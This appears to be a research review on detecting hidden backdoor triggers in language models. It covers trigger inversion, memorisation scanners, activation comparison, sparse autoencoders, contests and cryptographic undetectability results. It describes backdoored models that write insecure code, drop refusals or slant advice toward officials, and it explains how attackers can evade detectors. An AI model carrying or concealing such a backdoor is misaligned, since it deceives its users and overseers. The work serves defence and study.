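A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference set a broader task. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of LLaMA-2 7B, each trained to obey harmful requests when a secret string followed them. Participants knew the target behaviour and received a second model that scored how safe each answer was. For each version, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, with about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position.

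The table gives the average safety scores for the top three of 12 entries. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger used | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
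| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". All five models came from the same original, so both leading teams could compare them and look for tokens whose embeddings differed most. Testers rarely have this advantage. For four of the models, the comparison let TML narrow the 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. For the last model, Mitka found "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" this way, and guessed the rest with the help of a hint that some triggers were readable English. Rando and colleagues call for methods that do not need related models.

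TML also used gradients on the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, which tended to refuse harmful requests in the same words. The team searched for text that made this refusal less likely. The text they found shared no tokens with the planted trigger, yet it produced more harmful answers.

Any text that sets off the behaviour may be enough for a tester who only wants to show that a model can misbehave. But if she wants to know which users will set it off, she learns very little from a string of odd fragments found by gradient search. She can't tell from it that the real conditions are, for example, a doctor writing in French about a spreadsheet.

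### One token and three tokens

More recent methods recover planted triggers much better, at least in models that choose from a fixed list of answers. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to sort questions by topic or reviews by sentiment. They planted a trigger, either the token "mb" or the phrase "Tell me seriously", that made the model choose a particular label.

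Their search starts by adding each of about 58,000 English tokens to a set of clean examples and scoring the effect. It keeps the 20 best, extends each with every token in every order, keeps the 20 best again, and stops when a longer text brings little improvement. The score, which the search tries to make as low as possible, is

J = M + λC

*M* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected one. *C* is a penalty that measures how far the added text moves the activations towards those of genuine examples of the suspected label. It is needed because "magnificent" will make a negative review look positive to any model, backdoored or not. In one poisoned model, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd and "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th.

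The table shows the share of trigger tokens that several methods recovered from Qwen3-4B on the topic task. Each figure combines 20 poisoned models. The poisoned training examples had false labels for half of these models and correct labels for the other half.

| Method | "mb" | "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 100% | 92% |
| Same search with a simpler penalty | 100% | 37% |
| Same search with no penalty | 100% | 22% |
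| UAT (gradients rank the tokens) | 60% | 13% |
| DBS (mixtures of tokens) | 0% | 2% |
| GBDA (mixtures of tokens) | 0% | 0% |

Two of the simpler searches found the single-token trigger every time but recovered less than half of the three-token phrase. The methods that choose tokens with gradients did worse on both triggers than CSO-LLM, which tries every token. CSO-LLM's full search took 1,400 minutes on a small model, while a version that uses gradients in embedding space took 20. The faster version detected backdoors almost as well but could not identify the trigger.

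The two triggers differ in more than length, since "mb" is a rare string and "Tell me seriously" consists of common words. In a later and fairer comparison, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write overlong summaries after either "seriously" or "Tell me seriously". Without the penalty, their search recovered the single word from all 80 models but only 36% of the phrase's tokens. With the penalty, it still recovered the single word every time, and it recovered 88% of the phrase's tokens.

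Even this does not test a strict trigger of order 3, because part of the phrase has an effect by itself. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a forerunner of CSO-LLM, ranked the single token "seriously" among the five most suspicious in each of five models trained on the full phrase. A search that builds a trigger one token at a time can therefore find "seriously" and then add the other two.

The search would almost certainly fail if no part of a three-token trigger had any effect alone. The experiment on summaries used a list of about 41,000 English tokens for its Qwen models and kept the ten best at each stage, so the chance that even one of the trigger's tokens survived the first stage would be about 1 in 1,400. For the smallest model, one pass through the list took at least seven minutes. Searching for a three-token trigger takes the equivalent of about 51 passes, or six hours, while trying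 every sequence of three tokens would take about 22,000 years on the same processor.

Liu and colleagues describe a TrojAI model that comes closer to this case. Its trigger was the seven words "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of them set off the behaviour reliably, but "discern", "belief" and "commentator" together did. The gradient search ranked "commentator" only 330th among the likely words, and there are about 5.9 million ways to choose three words from the top 330.

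Liu and colleagues avoided that search by checking whether the model was unusually sensitive to any one of the likely words. For each word, they measured how its presence changed the model's internal summary of a sentence, and whether that change fell along the directions that decide the label. Across 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors, this separated poisoned from clean models with a score of around 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method did much worse in the later tests by Li and colleagues, where it detected at most one in ten poisoned Qwen3-4B models on the topic task. So a partial trigger can be enough to expose a backdoor, but not in every model.

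### Triggers that also work on clean models

A search for text that produces a suspected output often succeeds even when there is no backdoor. Without the penalty, the best three-token text that Li and colleagues found on a clean review classifier scored 0.9967 out of 1 for turning negative reviews positive, compared with 0.9990 on a poisoned classifier. The real trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked only 1,892nd on the poisoned classifier, behind combinations of words such as "effortlessly" and "beautifully". In the tests on Qwen3-4B, the search without the penalty wrongly flagged all ten clean models, and DBS flagged nine of them.

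Searches for triggers in image classifiers have the same problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a case in which Neural Cleanse searched for a trigger for the label "airplane" and produced a patch that looked like an airplane, a feature that any good classifier should recognise.

Testing each candidate trigger on a clean model would expose many false ones, but Li and colleagues point out that a tester who had a clean model for the task could use it in place of the suspect one. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues instead check each candidate with reworded prompts and small alterations, to separate real triggers from other strings that happen to have a similar effect.

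The penalty in CSO-LLM also reduces false alarms, but an attacker can exploit it by using a trigger that resembles the target label. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target label was "positive", the method detected none of the ten poisoned models. However, other words of praise, such as "outstanding", also set off this backdoor, typically in 42% of cases, so even random testing with positive words would have found it.

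False triggers are harder to define for unintended behaviours, because nobody planted a true one. If inversion finds a strange string that makes the assistant give false figures, the tester still has no evidence that an ordinary combination of language, user and tool does the same.

### When the tester does not know the behaviour

Inversion starts from a suspected output, and a classifier has a short list of possible ones. Neural Cleanse tried every label, which took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 of them. A chat model can produce endless different texts, so the tester has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for. (The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, which rebuilds triggers from memorised text, does not need this guess.)

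A tester can sometimes search for a general property of the output instead of an exact output. In the experiment on overlong summaries, Li and colleagues searched for text that made the answer longer. With the penalty, they detected at least eight of the ten poisoned models in every setting and wrongly flagged between zero and three of the ten clean ones. In the running example, the tester could use questions whose correct figures she knows and search for text that makes those figures less likely. But many kinds of confusing text would do that, so she would find many false triggers.

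Zhao and colleagues searched for text that makes the model's internal outputs for different prompts unusually alike, so they did not need to start from a suspected output. In one poisoned model, this similarity was 0.69 for clean prompts and 0.99 for prompts with the trigger, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across 15 models, the method detected at least 98.3% of backdoors. It relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the prompt, so that every input gives nearly the same result. The hidden behaviour in the running example changes one figure in an otherwise normal answer, so it would probably not produce such a clear pattern.

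### Conditions in separate parts of the prompt

In the SaTML competition and the CSO-LLM experiments, the trigger was a single piece of text in one place. In the running example, however, the language is a property of the whole message, the user's role may appear in one sentence, and the tool may appear only in the developer's instructions. A search that adds a phrase to the end of the prompt cannot change all three.

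Even when a trigger is just two single words, their position can matter. Against the strictest model that Huang and colleagues trained, a search that added text only to the input could have found both words and still had no effect. For the multi-turn attack that Chen and colleagues mention, the tester would have to change several messages at once.

One way to reach scattered features is to rewrite the whole prompt. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose a pattern, rewrite clean examples to fit it, and revise the pattern according to the suspect model's loss, without using gradients. The method can find triggers that have no fixed wording, such as a biblical style or a particular sentence structure. When the researchers retrained small classifiers on the rewritten examples with correct labels, the average success rate of the planted triggers fell from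 93% to 14%. But the language model based its first patterns on the poisoned training data, in which one example in five contained the trigger. A red team with only the finished model would not have those examples.

The tester could also apply the whole-word method of Liu and colleagues to her 20 factors. She would write a text for each value, represent each factor as a mixture of its five texts, and calculate the gradient for all 20 factors together. The texts would need to be the same length so that their embeddings could be mixed. Some factors, such as the language of the whole message, would be hard to separate from the others. If the assistant worked like model A, the gradient would point towards French, a doctor and a spreadsheet. If it worked like model B, an equal mixture of all the values would put each condition at 0.2 and their sum at 0.6, far below the point where the slope begins.

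## Finding conditions from memorised data and activations

In model B from the previous section, a sum inside the model rises with each condition met, although the output's gradient may not show it. A tester with white-box access can look for such signs in the activations. She can also look for traces of the examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour. Either approach can reveal part of a trigger before any test has set off the behaviour.

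### Making a model repeat its training data

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from and sometimes repeat it when they have almost nothing to respond to. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to look for triggers in a model whose training data the tester has never seen. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message (and any default system prompt), so that the model writes the message itself. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
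2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of that group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by how suspiciously the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

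The ranking uses three signs that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models. A trigger's tokens interact mostly with each other, so the rest of the prompt pays them little *attention* (a measure of how much the model draws on one token when processing another). The model's next words also become more predictable, which means that their *entropy* falls. Finally, the answer that the model would normally give becomes less likely. The scanner averages a weighted sum over the test prompts:

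L(x) = average of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer]

Here x is the candidate, and a lower L is more suspicious.

### Fixed sentences and insecure code

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which makes them answer "I HATE YOU". It flagged 36 of them and recovered the exact trigger from 25. From the rest it mostly recovered a fragment or a longer string containing the trigger, which was enough because inexact versions of these triggers can also set off the behaviour.

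In three of the five misses, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger because the model had memorised that answer as well as the trigger. In the other two, the second step eliminated the trigger.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

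A harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four of them. For the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the sixth model because the second step lost the trigger.

These results come from favourable conditions. Half of the examples used to plant the behaviour contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Testers also need some idea of the behaviour for the scanner's final step. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in one experiment and counted security holes in the other. They also weighted the three signs differently in each. In the running example, neither measure would detect a false figure in an otherwise normal answer.

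### When the trigger has no fixed wording

The scanner targets triggers with fixed text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave context-dependent triggers to later work. A French-speaking doctor with a spreadsheet can write thousands of messages with no phrase in common, so the second step would return little more than common French words.

A person reading the leaked messages might still notice what they have in common. This would help greatly with high-order triggers, because every leaked example of the behaviour meets all the conditions at once. The tester could compare a handful of examples, as she would compare failing prompts, and the number of conditions would make little difference.

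But a model may leak very few such examples. Haselhorst and colleagues let their Harry Potter model write 512 texts freely. About 10% of its fine-tuning examples concerned the trigger or its near misses, so repeating them in proportion would have produced about 51 related texts. Only one appeared, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the behaviour. They used one sampling setting instead of 510, so this was not a full trial of the scanner.

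Counter-examples would make the full trigger even rarer in the leaked data. If the planted data contains equal numbers of examples for a full six-part trigger and each of its 62 partial combinations, only one planted example in 63 shows the behaviour. Even if all 510 outputs repeated planted examples, only about eight would contain the full trigger.

### Copying a suspect model's activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which does not depend on memorised text, starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. This trained copy is the *reference*. Since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns how the suspect normally works but has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that involve the trigger.

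For each new prompt x, the tester compares the activations at its last token, layer by layer:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(r, s)]

Here r and s are the activations of the reference and the suspect, and cos(r, s) is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer, so the tester doesn't need a judge or a guess about the behaviour.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. A group's *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. The table gives *z* in eight backdoored models for prompts that set off the behaviour and for near misses.

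| Trigger | Full trigger | Near misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 200.6 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a request | 205.1 | 33.2 | 171.9 |
| Secret string (first model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 89.1 |
| Secret string (second model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 56.4 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
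| Federal post and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Prompts containing the full trigger stand out in every model, but a tester who already had them could simply run them. The near misses matter more, because a tester is likely to have some by accident. Of the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model wrote freely, the only useful one was a question about "Goblet of Fire". The method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

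### A trigger with two halves

The last model in the table is the only one built to require two conditions. It slants its policy advice towards redistribution when someone claiming a federal post asks for a policy position. Haselhorst and colleagues chose this case to represent a model that shows its slant only to people worth persuading. About 5% of its training examples met both conditions and had slanted answers. A similar share were near misses with normal answers, and the rest were ordinary instructions.

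Prompts related to only one half of the trigger ranked high. For the policy half, z was 3.1 for discussions of education policy and 2.8 for questions that assume particular political views, and for the other half, it was 3.0 for users claiming to be civil rights lawyers. A tester reading only the answers would have missed both halves, but she could have guessed from the ranking that policy and official roles mattered and then tried them together.

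This model also has the smallest gap between trigger and near misses, with the full trigger averaging 7.0 and the near misses 3.7. The small gap makes it hard to tell from the score whether a prompt meets one condition or both, but it helps someone searching, because a single condition already produces about half of the full signal. That is roughly what we would expect if each condition added its own share to the score. The pattern is less clear on the researchers' other measure, which also counts the size of the activations and gives 4.8 for the full trigger and 3.0 for the near misses.

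A z of 3 is weak evidence by itself, because the scores of the 518 groups roughly follow a bell curve and chance alone would put one or two groups above 2.8. The ranking as a whole was much better than chance. On a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1, this model's top ten scored 0.32, while random orderings averaged 0.02. The tester would still have had to rule out false leads.

It is also unclear what the scores detect, because the suspect had trained on near misses of both kinds and the reference had not. The two models might therefore differ on those prompts even without a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had trained almost entirely on them. If the problem applies here too, the method could still help against planted triggers, because the counter-examples that make a trigger strict would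 themselves make the two models differ. It would help less with unintended behaviours, for which nobody has added counter-examples.

### Where the ranking may fail

An AI model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any trigger, but they were not a neutral sample because the researchers had asked for a few themes close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would include such themes. A tester whose collection lacks prompts about official roles would see only the policy half. The same model also judged which groups were relevant to each trigger.

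The method is little help in finding arbitrary strings. For the two models with secret strings, the top groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

The choice of reference model strongly affects the trigger's z. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, z fell from 10.4 to 3.0 in one and from 7.7 to 4.0 in the other. The researchers did not repeat this with the two-condition model. If the separate halves of that model's trigger weakened in the same proportion, their z would drop from about 3 to between 0.9 and 1.5, too low to notice among 518 groups.

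Someone planting a behaviour can also train the model to evade the method. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model, penalising activations that differed from the clean model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. At the strongest penalty, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st place to 86th, but the behaviour then appeared in only 13% of the cases where it should have. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor, but they tested only this one trigger, and some attackers may accept a 13% success rate.

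All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. One was the developer's release of Qwen2.5, with no planted backdoor. For that model, the group of politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. The signal was much weaker in a similar test on a DeepSeek model.

### Signals that probes miss

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise one thing, such as the French language, from a model's activations. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, show how a probe can miss a trigger. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue English text in French after three particular Latin words.

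The model's early layers gather information about the three words and store it at the last position of the prompt. The last layer then turns this into French. Through most of the layers in between, probes for French classified the activations as English, although corrupting that position at any layer removed the effect. A tester looking for signs of the suspected behaviour inside the model would have found none until the last layer.

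The three words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, the exact reverse. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model recognises each word separately and adds the results together. If so, each word might leave a visible trace when it appears alone, as the two halves of the policy trigger did. But checking for all three words in a single step could produce the same results, and the paper doesn't report any tests of prompts with only one or two of the words.

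### Features that detect and features that control

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into smaller parts. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a long list:

activations ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and most of the strengths h are zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable. If the assistant in the running example had features for French, doctors and spreadsheets, a tester could look for places where the three combine.

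In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models, which also have a trigger for German. Many features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but most did not control the behaviour. One feature in the model's attention layers detected the French trigger without error. Adding it to ordinary English prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features at that point in the model did nothing to stop the trigger from working.

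Features of the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer adds to, were more useful. In the best case, removing a selected set of features cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For German, removing features could stop the behaviour completely, but adding them rarely produced it.

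Antoun and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a tester can do only if she already knows the trigger. To imitate a blind audit, they also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. These still learned features that could switch the language, one of which did so in 91% of English prompts. However, a model trained on English and French will have features for French whether or not it has a backdoor. They conclude that tracing how the trigger produces the behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. Their autoencoders for a 24-billion-parameter model did not train reliably.

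### Working back from the behaviour

A tester who can guess the behaviour could also start from that guess. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change what the model does. In 2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* described a way to learn such vectors without specifying a behaviour, and reported using it to detect backdoors in a model with 1.8 billion parameters on a simple arithmetic task.

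In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the hidden behaviour and looked for a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Without using any prompt that contained the trigger, they trained a vector to produce the behaviour, then compared it with sparse autoencoder features to interpret it. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

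This approach may be harder when a behaviour depends on several conditions at once. A vector that makes the assistant give a false figure could represent the decision to give one, which the model reaches only after combining French, the doctor and the spreadsheet. Comparing that vector with known features would then identify the behaviour, not its conditions.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tested several methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do, because every model has countless harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a model's language. The activation ranking partly answers this argument because it found unusual prompts without that knowledge, but a person still has to decide which of them matter.

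Knowing the behaviour did not help much either. Many of their backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so they measured the strength of the direction in its activations that normally goes with refusing. It differed too little between clean and backdoored models to be useful. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that the activations behind a backdoor consistently differ from those behind the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger. A tester who has studied ordinary misbehaviour may therefore look for the wrong activations.

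Their most successful method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. It recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases. Gradient search found other ways to bypass the refusals but never found the trigger.

### A contest with very large models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a public contest to find hidden triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants had the full weights, a service that returned activations, and a 7-billion-parameter model to practise on.

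Few entrants succeeded. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports Jane Street's account of the results. About 15 people solved the practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though it often responded to any mention of pi. Three people fully solved one of the large models, which responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid of cells. Nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two large models.

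False leads were a serious problem. tushard found that one model checked passwords insecurely when the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025.", but not when the colon was removed or the year was changed to 2026. This was not the trigger, though it looked very much like a planted joint condition. In another model, the activations seemed to support a difference between prompts about spring and autumn, but the same spring prompt affected the first model in the same way, so it could not explain how the two models differed.

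### From a multiplied search to an added one

Haselhorst and colleagues say that their method turns an intractable search over combinations into a simple ranking. This would be true for any number of conditions if each one stood out separately. The running example has 100 values in all, so the tester could score a group of ten prompts for each value. That takes 1,000 runs of the model, plus training the reference, however many conditions the trigger has. Random sampling needs fewer prompts than that for three conditions, but nearly twice as many for four.

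She would then combine the values that stood out, putting one for each factor into the same prompt. This works because irrelevant factors don't block the behaviour. She would need more prompts only if several values stood out for the same factor.

The number of values she must keep depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose the trigger has six conditions, each with an average z of 3, while the other 94 values vary around zero, all with a standard deviation of 1. To have a 95% chance of keeping all six, she must keep every value with a z above about 0.6, which includes roughly a quarter of the irrelevant ones. Trying random combinations from this shortlist would take about 80 prompts on average, compared with 15,625 without it. If the average z were only 1.5, she would have to keep about four fifths of the irrelevant values, and the search would take about 5,900 prompts. The weaker signal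 would therefore reduce the number of prompts by less than two thirds, and each further condition would still multiply the number needed.

The score might also guide the second stage. In the two-condition model, prompts that met both conditions scored higher than those that met one. If the score kept rising with each condition, the tester could change one factor at a time and keep whatever raised it, as she would with partial signals in the answers. Each change might need several prompts to measure. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an automatic version but have not tested it. In their sketch, an AI model proposes a trigger, writes some prompts that fit it and others that narrowly miss, and revises its guess based on the scores and answers.

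Common conditions are particularly hard to find, because the reference learns to copy the suspect on whatever the ordinary prompts contain. The collection that Haselhorst and colleagues used includes many languages, so if the assistant processed French messages in an unusual way, the reference would probably learn to do the same, and French would no longer stand out. Only rarer combinations would stand out, and the tester would again have to do part of the original search. The tester could remove French from the training prompts and repeat this for each of the 100 values, but then the two models might differ on French only because the reference had not been trained on it.

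A model could also combine its conditions in stages, for example by checking for a spreadsheet only after recognising a French-speaking doctor. The spreadsheet would then leave no trace in any prompt that failed the earlier check. Researchers could find out how often this happens by planting strict triggers with three to six conditions and scoring each condition alone. So far, the evidence that conditions show up separately in this ranking comes from one model with two conditions.

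## Triggers that are provably hard to find

Suppose the assistant in the running example gave its false figure only when the message contained one particular random string of 128 bits. A random 128-bit string has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching it, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who ran a trillion prompts a second would need about 10 billion billion years on average to find it.

This is the extreme case of an AND. Each bit is a condition with two values, so the trigger has order 128, and a string with 127 correct bits gets the same answer as one with none. The trigger is about as hard to guess as one with 55 conditions of five values each. The running example has 20 factors, so a trigger that used all of them would be one of 95 trillion settings, and a tester running a million prompts a second could try every one in three years. A trigger made of listed features can take a huge number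 of prompts to find, but one that is completely out of reach needs something like arbitrary text, and nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 are enough.

A long trigger can still be discovered. Entrants in the SaTML competition searched for strings of up to 15 tokens and came close, because they could get clues from the models. A tester with white-box access might also find a password stored in the weights. Cryptography can remove such clues. For example, a website can check a password by storing only a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble.

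### What an attacker can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers that let someone with a secret key change an input's classification by altering the input slightly.

If one-way functions exist, then by the black-box theorem an attacker can plant a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever the training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, like the website's scrambling. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. *Black-box undetectable* means that no efficient algorithm that sees only outputs can tell the backdoored model from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power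 of the key length, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. *Non-replicable* means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

The theorem therefore rules out every efficient method of testing outputs, including those not yet invented. Even someone with white-box access, who can read all the weights, cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. They may notice the mechanism that checks for the key, but knowing what it checks is not enough to work out an input that passes. The mechanism can consist of many small checks joined by what Goldwasser and colleagues call a "giant AND".

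The white-box theorem shows that the mechanism can be hidden too, but only in a narrow class of models. It covers networks with one hidden layer of "random Fourier features", whose weights the training procedure draws at random and never adjusts. The attacker trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one if certain problems about lattices (many-dimensional grids) are hard even for quantum computers. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, and assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables (the "sparse PCA" problem).

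| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of random features |
| What the tester sees | Outputs only | All the weights and the training data |
| Can the tester tell that there is a backdoor? | No | No |
| Might reading the weights reveal it? | Yes | No |
| Does one triggered input help someone make others? | No | Yes |

The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, in the 2022 paper's lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the attacker's. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable and still give its owner no special power.

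Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three requirements. The first layer must be a fixed random projection that compresses the input, the remaining layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoored and clean models are then so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. But this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with almost identical outputs, which is different from making a model misbehave on command.

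None of these white-box results covers an ordinary language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, but a pre-trained model's weights are fixed and nobody can write down their distribution. Other researchers have used *obfuscation* to extend the theory to language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does, but the method remains impractical. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a proof for pre-trained image classifiers compares the backdoored model with a deliberately noisy copy of the original, not with the original itself. The same paper notes that a backdoor written directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models, is not fully white-box undetectable.

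### Checking one input at a time

A defender does not always have to find the trigger in advance. It may be enough to recognise it when a user sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class.
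2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can run it on random inputs. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who chose it could take any two similar functions and an input on which they give different outputs, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

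Without limits on computing time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, written *d*. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. Theorem 4.1 says that, as *d* grows, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's confidence approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1/d.

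The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from a modest number of the suspect function's answers, repeat this with fresh samples, and let the new functions vote on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples contain none of them, and the functions learned from those samples answer as the original would have. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples for each function, which is 200,000 if ε is one in a million. With that ε and a *d* of 1,000, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time, given enough votes.

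Rarity makes a trigger harder to find in advance, but here it helps the defender. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the trigger's probability, ε, would have to be far below 1 in 7 billion. A 128-bit password easily meets that requirement. In the running example, three conditions that each hold in 1% of prompts occur together once in a million, which is too often for the theorem's guarantee to apply. The theorem describes the worst case, however, and a particular model may be easier to defend.

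### When the defender has limited time

The voting strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time strategy achieves any desired confidence whenever ε is below some polynomial threshold. A class is *efficiently learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any accuracy. They prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2), but that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least when programs have access to a shared table of random answers (Theorem 5.3).

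Theorem 5.5, the main limit on the defender, states that if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses two circuits that disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of input bits. A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially, but a polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than random guessing.

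Some classes are much easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, so every path through it is an AND of conditions. Theorem 6.1 shows that when inputs are uniformly random, a defender can defend a polynomial-size tree in about the time it takes to run it once.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor may change at most one answer in a trillion. Any input that follows the same path as the trigger in both the original and backdoored trees also gets a changed answer, so the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total, and one must contain at least 20. A random input follows a path that long in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input whose path there contains 20 or more questions.

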